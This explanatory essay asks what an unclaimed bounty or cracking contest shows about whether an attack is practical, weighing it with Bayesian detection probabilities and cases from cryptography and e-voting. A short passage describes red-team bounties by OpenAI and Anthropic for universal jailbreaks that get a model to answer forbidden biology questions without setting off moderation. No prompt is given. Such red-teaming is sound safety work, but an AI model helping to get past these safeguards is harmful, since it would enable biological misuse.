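# What an unclaimed bounty or challenge shows about whether an attack is practical

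## What an unclaimed prize is said to prove

Companies, public bodies and researchers sometimes issue challenges, which are offers of money to anyone who can break a particular system, for example by reading an encrypted message, factoring a large number, getting into a voting server or making a chatbot answer a forbidden question. Often nobody collects, and people then cite the unclaimed prize as evidence that the feared attack is not practical. An attack is practical if a stated kind of attacker could carry it out with a stated amount of time, money and access. A prize is unclaimed if there is no accepted and publicly known success by the date in question.

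In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier stated the inference bluntly in order to attack it: "We offered a prize to break the target, and no one did", so the target is secure. Sponsors tend to word it more softly. Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ* explained that the messaging company hoped its 2013 contest would either reveal a flaw or provide "indirect evidence" that decrypting its traffic is hard. Swiss Post, which runs an electronic voting system for several Swiss cantons, invites the public to attack a copy of it. In Swiss Post's *Hackers put e-voting system to the test* (2022), its head of communication services remarked that nobody had got in, and that this "says something about our system's high level of security". Swiss Post's *Digital democracy*, in the annual report for 2025, used stronger wording, stating that the latest test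 had "once again confirmed" the system's high standards.

### Four kinds of offer

A one-off cracking contest has a fixed target, a fixed goal and a closing date. In its 2013–14 contest, Telegram gave entrants a description of the encryption, the apps' source code and a running log of encrypted traffic from a user named Paul. Every day Paul sent a secret email address to a user named Nick. To win $200,000, an entrant had to recover that address and send it a description of the attack. Entrants could send altered packets to the server, but Telegram would release tools for more complicated interference only if nobody had won by March. In a later round, it offered $300,000 and let entrants act as the Telegram server, passing messages between users and tampering with them. That round closed in February 2015 without a winner, as Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) records.

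A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reported security flaws, with rewards usually graded by severity. The browser maker Netscape ran one as early as 1995. Telegram pays $500 to $100,000 or more for any report that leads it to change its code or configuration. Attackers can look wherever they like and earn something for a modest flaw, so a bounty rarely goes entirely unclaimed, and the unclaimed part is the top grade.

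Swiss Post's tests combine the two forms, with a closing date and payment by severity. Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*, reports that testers submitted 85 reports between 6 and 24 July 2026. Swiss Post confirmed six of them and paid about 38,000 francs. It rated one finding "high", because the flaw could have affected the availability of the voting server, and none "critical". "Passed" in the headline therefore means that no finding was rated critical, although testers were paid for less severe ones. In the 2024 test, Swissinfo reported, a critical flaw would have earned 50,000 francs, and the only confirmed finding earned 4,500.

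Cryptographers favour the graded challenge, a series of increasingly difficult instances. RSA Data Security published messages encrypted under secret keys of different lengths and paid for each key recovered. By early February 1997, Ian Goldberg, at Berkeley, had found a 40-bit key for the cipher RC5. A notice circulated with Kaliski (1997), *Further to Goldberg's Cracking Accomplishments*, listed twelve prizes still open, one for a message under the 56-bit cipher DES and eleven for RC5 keys of between 48 and 128 bits. The task stays the same and only its size grows, so the results show the largest instance solved so far rather than just whether an attack succeeded.

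In invited testing with a prize, the sponsor decides who may try. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was open to vetted specialists. To earn $25,000, a tester had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that gets the model past its safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. The prompt had to get all five of the programme's biological safety questions answered from a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. A non-disclosure agreement covered all findings in the April programme, so outsiders might never hear of a success and can infer less from the absence of a publicly known winner.

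### Four conclusions that people run together

Someone who says "nobody won, so we're fine" may have any of these in mind:

- No attack exists.
- An attack exists, but it costs more than some amount.
- The people who tried did not find an attack in the time they had.
- Nobody seriously looked.

An unclaimed prize is compatible with all four claims. Two of them, "no attack exists" and "an attack costs too much", are about the target, and they are what a buyer or a regulator wants to know. The other two are about the search. Most bad arguments from unclaimed prizes draw a conclusion about the target from a fact about the search, without any account of how good the search was.

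The same confusion also arises without prizes. Grigg and Gutmann claimed in 2011 that in fifteen years no one had lost money to an attack on a properly designed cryptosystem on the internet or in commerce. According to Financial Cryptography's *Dan Bernstein rises to the Shamir-Grigg-Gutmann challenge* (2013), the cryptographer Dan Bernstein responded in a talk by asking whether people who say this mean that such attacks are infeasible. The claim would also be true if the attacks were feasible but took more resources than other ways in. Adi Shamir's 2002 remark that attackers usually bypass the cryptography, quoted alongside the claim, points toward this explanation.

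An unclaimed prize can support "an attack costs more than some amount" without supporting "no attack exists". Suppose a sponsor encrypts a message under a 56-bit key and offers $10,000 for the text. An attack exists, since anyone can try every key until the output reads like English. Suppose also that a billion trials cost one cent (an invented price). There are 2^56 keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16, so trying them all costs about $720,000. On average the right key turns up halfway through, for about $360,000. Nobody would spend that to win $10,000, so the prize goes unclaimed.

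An observer who didn't know the price of computing could reasonably conclude from the unclaimed prize that the key costs more than $10,000 to recover, provided that people with the right machines had heard of the offer and wanted the money. It would be wrong to conclude that no attack exists, because there was one from the start. At the same computing price, a 40-bit key costs at most $11 to recover. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the average cost of recovering the 56-bit key drops to $3,600 and somebody collects the prize, although the cipher has not changed.

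### The case against contests, and the reply

Schneier has three objections to the proviso about people with the right machines. They are best read as ways a practical attack could exist even though the prize is unclaimed.

Schneier considers the rules of contests unfair. Cryptanalysts normally assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret: the algorithm, the source code, perhaps some of the plaintext. They also count partial results, such as an attack that is too slow to use but shows that a cipher is weaker than advertised. Contest sponsors disclose less and define winning narrowly. Jaws Technologies, for example, published an encrypted file and asked for the plaintext without explaining the algorithm. Few academic cryptanalysts will reverse-engineer a hidden algorithm for a contest. Schneier lists six systems, including the DVD cipher and Netscape's random-number generator,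 that researchers broke within months of disclosure, although some had been in wide use for years. He also cites FEAL, a cipher that cryptographers broke repeatedly even though nobody won its contest.

He next objects that the analysis is uncontrolled. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a target, the sponsor cannot tell whether they did 1,000 hours of distinct analysis or repeated the same 100 hours ten times, or whether any of them knew what they were doing. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, applied this objection to the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group that had offered $10,000 for stripping its copy protection out of sample songs. Researchers said they had broken four of the technologies, and the group conceded two. He asked why anyone should trust the others, even if the group's count was right.

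The last objection is that prizes are poor incentives. Good cryptanalysts have paid work, or problems that will earn them a publication. In a contest, they may find nothing, lose to someone faster, or face an unknown sponsor who refuses to pay. Schneier estimates that a typical prize pays for too little of an expert's time to allow a thorough analysis. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply posted to a mailing list that same month, adds another reason: someone who finds an attack may keep it secret until the product ships, then make far more money from it.

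Schneier closes with an example that covers most of these points. He could offer $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his house and steals a book. If nobody does, he concludes, the contest "proved nothing". Perhaps no competent burglar heard of the offer, or those who did were busy. One may have forged the title to the house instead, or got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something better to take.

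That sentence is stronger than the rest of the essay supports, because Schneier makes exceptions. He calls RSA's factoring and secret-key challenges fair and good, because researchers already wanted to factor numbers and build key-searching machines, and the contests only drew attention to that work. He also accepts the public competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, and his own company's $10,000 prize for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish, which did not define a winning result. He trusts a system according to how much analysis it has been through. In a later post, *Schneier's Law*, he holds that the only way to prove an algorithm strong is to have the best cryptographers analyze it for years. But when years of analysis fail to break an algorithm, that is also people trying and failing. Schneier accepts failure as evidence when he knows who failed and how hard they tried,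 and he doubts that he can learn this from a contest.

The opposing view comes from the economics of security. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Suppose a developer offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so the developer can then claim that the cost to break is at least the reward. Schechter read RSA's prizes of up to $200,000 the same way, as a reassuring lower bound on the cost to break.

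On this view, an unclaimed prize is better evidence of security the larger it is and the longer it stands. Lie and Satyanarayanan argue this in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems* and propose that an independent body certify products that survive a challenge. They concede that nobody knows exactly how prize size and duration relate to security, and they doubt that surviving ten months makes a system ten times as secure as surviving one. They also agree with Schneier's criticisms, but only as applied to the way vendors had run contests so far. Telegram defended contests in 2015 by saying that open code makes scrutiny possible and contests give people a reason to do it.

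Schechter's bound holds only if people who can break the system hear of the reward, find it worth their while and report what they find. Schneier and his correspondent deny that these conditions hold. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, develops Schechter's proposal but grants part of their case. He notes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because finders also face risk and transaction costs, and the developer will never hear of a flaw that is worth more than the reward on the black market or to a finder who means to exploit it. The dispute is largely about facts that differ from one challenge to the next, so a general verdict on contests is not much help in judging a particular one.

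### "Proves nothing" and "is no evidence"

Many practitioners take a position in between. When someone announced a cracking contest on a security mailing list, its moderator, Blue Boar (2002), wrote in *Re: Challenge* that a break proves the thing broken, but that "it not being broken doesn't prove anything". Herley (2016) makes the scholarly version of this argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet.

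An unclaimed prize does not prove that no practical attack exists, because no challenge rules out every other explanation for the lack of a claim. It can still be evidence if the prize was more likely to go unclaimed without a practical attack than with one. It is no evidence only when a practical attack would have had no chance of producing an accepted public claim, as with a contest that nobody heard of. If there was any chance, the unclaimed prize is some evidence, though perhaps very little. Herley's argument is compatible with this, because he applies it to predictions with no time limit, such as "Someone will break this eventually", which can never be proved false. A prediction that someone will collect the prize by 24 July can be proved false, and a claim that an attack is practical, with a stated attacker and cost, is bounded in much the same way.

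Swiss Post's history suggests that a public test is more likely to find a flaw when researchers study the source code. During a test in early 2019, researchers who did so found a major flaw in the part of the e-voting system that lets outsiders verify a result, as Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reported. Officials said the test had revealed "critical errors", and Swissinfo reported that the system would not be available for the nationwide votes in May. Public tests can therefore catch serious flaws, so the absence of similar findings since then deserves some weight. How much depends on whether the later testers could and did look as closely.

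The other half of the middle position, that a break proves weakness, also needs checking. Craig Gidney describes a recent competition for breaking cryptographic keys with a quantum computer. After the judges had picked a winner, a programmer replaced the quantum steps in the winning code with random numbers and got results indistinguishable from the originals. The sponsor had accepted a claim that was not backed by a practical attack.

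Anyone who has to decide what a particular unclaimed prize shows therefore has several questions to answer, and this is a sensible order to take them in:

1. How probable was the silence if the attack is practical, how probable if it is not, and how far should the difference move an opinion held beforehand?
2. Did the rules allow the attack that people actually fear, and would the judges have recognised a success?
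3. Was the prize worth trying for, and would a person who succeeded have done better to claim it than to sell the attack or use it?
4. How much skilled work went into the search?
5. In cryptography, where some challenges have stood open for decades, what did the silence turn out to mean?
6. Do the answers carry over to AI systems, whose safeguards and behaviour may change while the offer stands?
7. What would a sponsor have to arrange in advance for an unclaimed prize to be informative?

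## Calculating how much the absence of a claim should change belief

Bayes' rule turns an unclaimed prize into a change of belief. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that someone gave to a practical attack before hearing how the challenge went. It also needs a likelihood ratio. Here that is the probability of an unclaimed prize if there is no practical attack, divided by the probability of an unclaimed prize if there is one. In terms of odds, the update is a single multiplication:

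new odds against a practical attack = old odds against × likelihood ratio

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the challenge would have produced an accepted public claim if the attack were practical. The prize goes unclaimed with probability 1 − d if the attack is practical and with probability 1 if it isn't, assuming the sponsor so rarely pays someone by mistake that the possibility can be ignored. The likelihood ratio in favor of there being no practical attack is then 1/(1 − d), and a prior probability p that the attack is practical falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

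Sponsors sometimes make mistakes, as in the quantum competition Gidney described, but false awards would have to be common to change the ratio much. A 5% chance of paying a false claim would make the ratio 5% smaller.

The ratio grows slowly at first and then very fast as d approaches 1. It is 2 when d is 0.5, 10 when d is 0.9, and 100 when d is 0.99. An unclaimed prize can therefore overturn a firm opinion only if a practical attack would almost certainly have led to a claim.

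### The four factors

Nobody can observe d directly, but four things have to happen before the public hears of a winner, and their probabilities are easier to think about one at a time:

d = t × f × m × c

- t is the probability that a capable person seriously tries.
- f is the probability that the attempt succeeds in time.
- m is the probability that the success meets the rules.
- c is the probability that the person claims the prize, the sponsor accepts the claim and the result becomes public.

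The four factors can be multiplied because each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and all four are conditional on the attack being practical. So f is the chance that people able to carry out the attack succeed if the attack works, which is different from the expected share of entrants who succeed. If several such people try, f is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and m and c likewise apply to all the successes as a group.

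The value of f therefore depends on how the person asking defines "practical". A three-week contest has a low f for an attack that would take a specialist three months, however good the entrants are, but may have a high f for one that takes three days.

### A weak challenge and a strong one

The values below are invented. The weak challenge might be a short contest with a modest prize and somewhat narrow rules. The strong one might offer a substantial prize, full source code and judges researchers trust.

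| | Weak challenge | Strong challenge |
|---|---|---|
| t, a capable person seriously tries | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| f, the attempt succeeds in time | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| m, the success meets the rules | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| c, it is claimed, accepted and public | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| d, detection probability | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Likelihood ratio against a practical attack | 1.24 | 4.4 |
| Belief in a practical attack, starting from 50% | 45% | 19% |
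| Belief in a practical attack, starting from 90% | 88% | 67% |

The weak challenge has no obvious flaw. If the attack is practical, a capable person more likely than not tried it, had an even chance of succeeding, and would probably have satisfied the rules and been paid. But multiplying these four probabilities gives about a one in five chance of a paid claim, so the unclaimed prize lowers an undecided observer's belief that the attack is practical by only five percentage points.

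The strong challenge provides much more evidence, but an observer who started at 90% should still think a practical attack is about twice as likely as not. Moving that observer from 90% to even odds would take a ratio of 9, which requires a d of 0.89, and the strong challenge already has every factor at 0.9 or above.

Observers with different priors will still disagree after the challenge, but they can agree on the ratio, which is a reason to report d separately from any final probability. Suppose a well-studied cipher has a 5% chance of having a practical attack before its vendor runs the weak challenge. If the prize goes unclaimed, that chance falls to about 4%. The vendor could truthfully announce that a practical attack is only 4% likely after the contest, although almost all of that confidence predates it.

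### The ceiling

Since no factor can exceed 1, d can't be larger than the smallest of the four. If t is 0.6, then d is at most 0.6 and the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. Even if the other three factors are all 1, that lowers an observer's probability only from 50% to 29%, or from 90% to 78%.

If running the challenge for longer only raises f, it adds limited evidence. In the weak challenge, raising f to 1 gives a d of 0.38 and a ratio of 1.6, which lowers an undecided observer's belief that the attack is practical to 38%. Lie and Satyanarayanan's claim that an unclaimed prize is better evidence the longer it stands therefore holds only until d reaches the ceiling set by t. A longer run gets past that ceiling only if it brings in capable people who would not otherwise have tried. A bigger prize might bring them in, but neither a bigger prize nor more time helps if the rules exclude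 the feared attack.

The ceiling is useful because it depends only on m. If someone thinks there is an even chance that the rules would disqualify the attack (m = 0.5), the ratio is at most 2, however many experts took part.

### Counting failed attempts

Sponsors often report how many people tried, and the rule of three is a standard way to turn a run of failures into an upper bound on the probability of success. If an event has not happened in any of n cases, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. The statistician Hanley set out the rule in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Surgeons need it when they have performed a new operation many times without a death.

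Suppose each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 failures. Eypasch and colleagues give this rule for n above 30. After ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

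*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) illustrates the rule with proofreading. Twenty pages without a typo suggest that fewer than 15% of pages contain one, and two hundred such pages would lower the bound to 1.5%. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of pages checked, so it never reaches zero.

For a challenge, the rule gives an upper bound on the chance that one more attempt like those already made would succeed. The 95% means that if the true success rate were above the bound, this many attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the system is safe.

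An attacker's work doesn't divide neatly into attempts, so hours are often a better unit. If successes arrive at a constant rate of r per hour of skilled work, the probability of no success in T hours is e^(−rT), and the 95% upper bound on r after T hours without a success is about 3/T. For 1,000 hours, that bound is 0.003 per hour, or an average of at least 333 hours per success. The same calculation works for the hours that the AI company Anthropic has reported for its jailbreak challenges.

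The same expression gives a value for f. Suppose a skilled attacker needs 500 hours on average to find a practical attack. A thousand hours of distinct work would find it with probability 1 − e^(−2), or 0.86. If the thousand hours were instead the same 100 hours of work repeated ten times, as Schneier feared, f would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18. With the strong challenge's values for the other three factors, the likelihood ratio is 3.9 for distinct work and 1.2 for repeated work, although the timesheets would be the same in both cases.

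### When attempts fail together

This kind of repetition breaks the rule's main assumption, that the attempts are independent. Entrants read the same papers, download the same tools and start with the obvious ideas. An idea that fails for one entrant will usually fail for the next.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out the consequences for safety software, with a nuclear plant's protection system as their example. They wanted to know what a long run of tests without a failure shows if the tests may be correlated. For a challenge, the counterpart of a software failure is a successful attack. Their model, which they took from the statistician Klotz, has two parameters. One is x, the chance that any given attempt succeeds. The other is λ, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attempt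 before it did. The probability that all n attempts fail is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

When λ equals x, the previous result doesn't affect the next one, and the expression reduces to the independent case, (1 − x)^n. When λ is 1, every attempt has the same outcome as the one before, and the expression reduces to 1 − x, the probability that a single attempt fails. Fifty failed attempts then provide no more evidence than one.

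Take fifty attempts with a 10% chance of success each:

| λ, chance that a success follows a success | Probability that all fifty attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 52% |
| 1 | 90% |

If λ is 0.9, a target with a success rate of 10% would survive fifty attempts more than half the time. The rule of three appears to rule out that rate, because it gives an upper bound of 6% after fifty failures.

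According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), assuming that tests are independent sometimes makes little or no difference to an assessment and sometimes makes too much difference to ignore. The paper also reports that a system with no recorded failures can deserve less confidence than one with some. Similarly, a bounty that has received no reports can justify less confidence than one that has received some. The six findings that Swiss Post confirmed in its 2026 test are evidence that competent people were looking and that the sponsor accepts valid reports. If a bounty has no reports, it may be because nobody looked.

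The rule also assumes that the attempts come from the population that matters. Salako and Zhao consider test demands drawn at random from the operational profile, the mix of demands that a system meets in real use. Entrants to a challenge, however, choose themselves. If 200 hobbyists work independently and all fail, the bound on the next hobbyist's chance of success is 1.5%. That bound doesn't apply to an intelligence agency with a specialised team, and it still wouldn't if another 200 hobbyists failed. In the four-factor formula, t accounts for this problem, since a person counts as capable only if they could carry out the attack that people fear.

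### Repeating a challenge that has a defect

Repeated challenges raise the same problem on a larger scale, because multiplying the likelihood ratios of successive rounds can overstate the evidence. For ten rounds of the weak challenge, each with a ratio of about 1.24, multiplication would give a combined ratio of 8.4 and lower an undecided observer's probability from 50% to 11%.

But suppose the sponsor reuses the rules each time. The m of 0.8 stands for a 20% chance that those rules exclude the feared attack, and if they exclude it in the first round, they exclude it in all ten. Only the other three factors get a fresh draw. If the rules are sound, each round has a detection probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.24, and all ten miss a practical attack with probability 0.76^10, or about 0.064. The chance of ten unclaimed prizes despite a practical attack is therefore

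0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064 = 0.25

The ratio is 4.0 rather than 8.4, and the undecided observer ends with a 20% belief that the attack is practical. Even a thousand more rounds would not raise the ratio above 5. If the 40% chance that no capable person bothers also applies once to all the rounds together, perhaps because the prize never changes, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.9.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) describes a medical example of a shared defect. Many doctors believed that hormone replacement therapy prevented heart disease, because observational studies kept finding a benefit. A large randomised trial then found an increased risk. The women who took hormones in those earlier studies had been healthier, better educated and less obese to begin with. Each new observational study had the same bias, so agreement among the studies did not protect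 against it.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their sources of error differ and someone has checked that each method works. Mayo gives the example of weighing herself on three scales. All three show a gain of about four pounds, and all three register the correct extra weight when she picks up three one-pound books. It would be a strange coincidence if they were all right about the books but wrong about her. Similarly, a source-code review, a bounty and an invited test by paid specialists can together provide stronger evidence than three runs of one contest, provided someone has shown that each can catch a real flaw.

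### Absence of evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people sometimes use to dismiss this reasoning, can't be literally true. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, restates the argument with Sober's example of an expedition that digs for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Suppose the expedition is more likely to find such a fossil if the form existed than if it didn't. Then it is less likely to find nothing if the form existed, because the probabilities of finding and not finding add up to 1 on either hypothesis. The same arithmetic applies to an unclaimed prize. Sober reads the slogan charitably, as meaning that absence is usually very weak evidence, which is a fair description of the weak challenge.

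Logicians call inferring that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true the argument from ignorance. Textbooks often list it as a fallacy, with exceptions. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* describes the mainstream view that the argument is cogent if "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". For a challenge, that condition means a d of 1. No real challenge meets it, but a d of 0.77 comes much closer than 0.19, so under the formula the absence of a claim lowers belief that the attack is practical by more.

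In practice, speakers leave the condition out. Cummings (2015) examined official statements that there was "no evidence" of a public health risk, about subjects including mad cow disease, genetically modified food and breast implants. Speakers generally used these statements to discount the risk. A sponsor who says nobody has claimed the prize is often doing the same, and the listener should ask how likely a claim would have been.

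Sanford Goldberg has written most directly about that question, including in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In an article for the Illinois Times, he describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, reasoning that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the decline had received little news coverage. Goldberg contrasts this with a collapse of the Eiffel Tower, which everyone would know about.

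*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for a reliable inference of this kind: a source exists, it covers the subject reliably, enough time has passed, the source has been silent, and the listener is receptive. The observer of a challenge starts with the silence, and the first three conditions correspond roughly to the four factors. Receptivity is an additional condition, because the factor c covers whether a success becomes public, but an observer who never looks at specialist journals will miss a success reported in one. It is therefore worth spending an hour checking that a prize is unclaimed before reasoning from it.

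Mayo would object to the use of a prior. In her account, evidence supports a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any. If the test had little chance of finding them, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". A claim can be very probable and still be badly tested, as with the well-studied cipher in the vendor's contest. Asking whether a test is severe is close to asking whether d is high. The two approaches differ on a challenge like the weak one, which a Bayesian counts as slight evidence and a severe tester might not count at all. This difference matters little here because the shift is only five percentage points.

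Both approaches face a more serious difficulty. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* points out that the denial of a precise hypothesis usually covers many other hypotheses, and that Mayo has as much trouble as any Bayesian in saying how probable a result is given only that one of them is true. The same difficulty arises with "a practical attack exists", which covers both crude attacks that a good challenge would catch and subtle ones that it would probably miss.

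Suppose an observer assigns a 25% probability to a crude attack with a d of 0.77, 25% to a subtle one with a d of 0.1, and 50% to neither. After the prize goes unclaimed, the crude attack falls to 7% and the subtle one rises to 29%. The total drops from 50% to 36%, which is reassuring overall, but an observer who mainly feared the subtle attack should now be slightly more worried about it. Its probability rises because an unclaimed prize was more likely under the subtle attack than, on average, under the other two possibilities. A sponsor can avoid hiding such a shift in a single total by stating which attack and which attacker the challenge was meant to test.

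Brewer raises a different objection to the probabilistic approach in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* Scientists who study the distant past often reason from missing evidence even where they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer defends this practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether the evidence would have survived. An unclaimed prize can likewise prompt someone to find out who entered and why others stayed away. Those enquiries may well be more informative than the unclaimed prize, but they don't raise a low d.

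### The objection that the factors are guesses

There are no established values for t or c, and reasonable people may disagree about both. Strevens describes the same problem for the fossil expedition. If the expedition finds the fossil, everyone agrees that the intermediate form existed, whatever they thought of the odds of finding it. If it finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely such a creature was to leave a fossil and how likely the diggers were to come across it, and experts differ on both. They agree that the result counts against the form's existence but not on how much, so they can't tell whether the form probably never existed or the search was too small. Strevens suggests the slogan really means that absence is typically not objective evidence.

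Challenges have the same asymmetry. A verified break settles the matter regardless of who entered or how large the prize was, while interpreting an unclaimed prize requires four debatable numbers. But Strevens presents his reading as an interpretation of the slogan, and he thinks the doctrine may go too far, since it implies that fruitless searching never counts unless the searchers have covered everything. He also treats objectivity as a matter of degree, which leaves room for a useful reply.

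People who can't agree on a value can often agree on a range. Suppose they agree that t is between 0.5 and 0.8, f between 0.4 and 0.8, m between 0.8 and 0.95, and c between 0.7 and 0.95. Then d is 0.11 if every factor is at its lowest and 0.58 if every factor is at its highest. The likelihood ratio is between 1.1 and 2.4, so an observer who began at 50% should end somewhere between 30% and 47%. That range is wide, but it is narrow enough to rule out both a press release's claim that the system is proven secure and the view that the challenge was worthless.

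Salako and Zhao use a formal version of this reply, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, for example 90% confidence that the software fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. The assessor then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs allows. Doubts about whether the tests are independent are handled in the same way. The assessor states how probable it is that the tests are correlated, and then calculates the result for the worst case consistent with that probability.

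Worst-case figures cause problems of their own if people use them as ordinary estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when used in a later calculation, and recommends being candid rather than conservative. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when several such bounds are combined. The four-factor product is very vulnerable to this. If the best estimate for each factor is 0.9, d is 0.66 and the ratio is 2.9. An analyst who lowers each factor to 0.7 to be safe gets a d of 0.24 and a ratio of 1.3, which discards most of the evidence.

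To get a single ratio, an observer who is unsure of d should use the average of its plausible values. If the challenge is equally likely to have been the weak one or the strong one, the average d is 0.48, which gives a ratio of 1.9. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 2.8, which is too high.

Sometimes t is so uncertain that the calculation is of little use. If a challenge matches the strong one in every other respect but t could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, the ratio ranges from 1.04 to 4.4, and an observer who started at 50% could end up anywhere from 49% down to 19%. Finding out who tried is then more useful than running the challenge again.

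## Checking that the rules match the real attack and that claims are judged correctly

Of the four factors in the detection probability, m is the easiest to estimate, because most of the evidence for it is in the published rules. An observer can compare them with a description of the feared attack and judge whether someone who carried it out would have won. The part of c that concerns acceptance takes more research, because it depends on who judged the claims and what they could check.

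Lie and Satyanarayanan propose a format for a challenge's terms that makes this comparison possible. The vendor specifies a goal for the attacker, constraints on the attacker (no physical access, for example), a time period and a reward. The scenario should be one a real attacker might reasonably face once the system is in use. If nobody succeeds, the certificate lists those terms and an expiry date, so a buyer learns what people failed to do, under which constraints and for how much money. For a set of login systems, they suggest that every product face the same scenario, in which entrants attack a running system and also eavesdrop on successful logins. An unclaimed prize on those terms is evidence about attacks by eavesdroppers, but hardly any evidence about attacks by someone who steals the password database.

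### Comparing the rules with the attack

Seven features of a challenge are worth comparing with the feared attack, since each can make the entrants' task harder or easier than a real attacker's.

| Feature | Harder than reality | Easier than reality |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | The sponsor hides an algorithm that a real attacker could extract from the product | The sponsor publishes source code that a real attacker would not have |
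| Access | Entrants see only encrypted traffic, while a real attacker might run the server | Entrants start with an insider's account |
| Permitted methods | The rules ban bribing staff or tricking users | Entrants can probe openly without legal risk |
| Configuration | The target is a minimal, freshly patched copy | The sponsor switches off some of the usual defences |
| Time | The contest lasts three weeks and the product will be in use for ten years | Entrants have longer than the secret will stay valuable |
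| Feedback | Entrants learn only whether a final answer won | Entrants see at once how far each attempt got |
| Definition of winning | Only a complete break counts | A partial weakness counts |

An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that an attack is impractical if the rules make the attack harder than it would be in reality. If the rules exclude the attack altogether, m is zero for that attack, and if they only slow it down, f falls.

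Rules that are easier than reality have the opposite effect. Suppose a real attacker, who does not have the source code, would need 1,000 hours on average to find an attack, someone with the code would need 200, and a contest attracts 400 hours of distinct work. Using the formula from the previous section, f is 0.33 if the sponsor withholds the code and 0.86 if the sponsor provides it. With the strong challenge's values for the other three factors, providing the code raises the likelihood ratio from 1.4 to 3.9. Feedback, which Anthropic gave to entrants in its public jailbreak demo, helps in the same way because entrants waste less time on approaches that can't work.

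Generous rules make a win harder to interpret. If somebody breaks a system with an insider's account and half its defences switched off, the sponsor has learned about a flaw but not whether an outsider could exploit it.

An observer should not average the seven rows into a general impression of fairness. A contest may publish its source code, run for a year and give detailed feedback, but if the feared attacker controls the server and the entrants can't, m is zero for that attack and the other six rows make no difference. So it is better to go through the table once for each attack than once for each challenge. Almost every sponsor forbids bribery and deception, usually for good legal reasons, so an unclaimed prize is rarely evidence about attackers who use them, though it can still be good evidence about technical attacks.

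A challenge can define winning too narrowly or too broadly. A sponsor who pays only for recovered plaintext will not hear about the partial results that Schneier wants counted, although these are often an early warning. His own company offered a prize for the best criticism of Twofish, which attracts partial results. But somebody's criticism is always the best, so there can hardly be an unclaimed prize to interpret.

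### Weak systems that survived their contests

Cryptographers broke the cipher FEAL repeatedly, but nobody won its contest, partly because of the rules. In the mid-1980s, FEAL's designers published a file of ciphertext and, Schneier recalls, offered a prize to the first person to recover the plaintext. The attacks that broke FEAL used differential cryptanalysis, then linear cryptanalysis and other statistical methods.

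In differential cryptanalysis, the analyst encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference carries through to the ciphertexts. In linear cryptanalysis, the analyst looks for statistical relations between the bits of the key and the bits of many known plaintexts and their ciphertexts. In their standard forms, both methods need plaintext matched with ciphertext. The contest supplied no plaintext, so an expert who could recover a FEAL key from matched pairs had no pairs to use.

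A real eavesdropper often has more access than the FEAL contest allowed, so the contest was harder in that respect. Letters and file formats begin in predictable ways, so the eavesdropper can guess some of the plaintext, and an attacker can sometimes get a target to encrypt a message of the attacker's choosing.

Suppose, generously, that one in ten people who could break FEAL with matched pairs could also have done it with ciphertext alone. Then m is 0.1, and the likelihood ratio is at most 1.11, even if every cryptographer entered and would have claimed the prize. An observer who started at 50% could go no lower than 47%.

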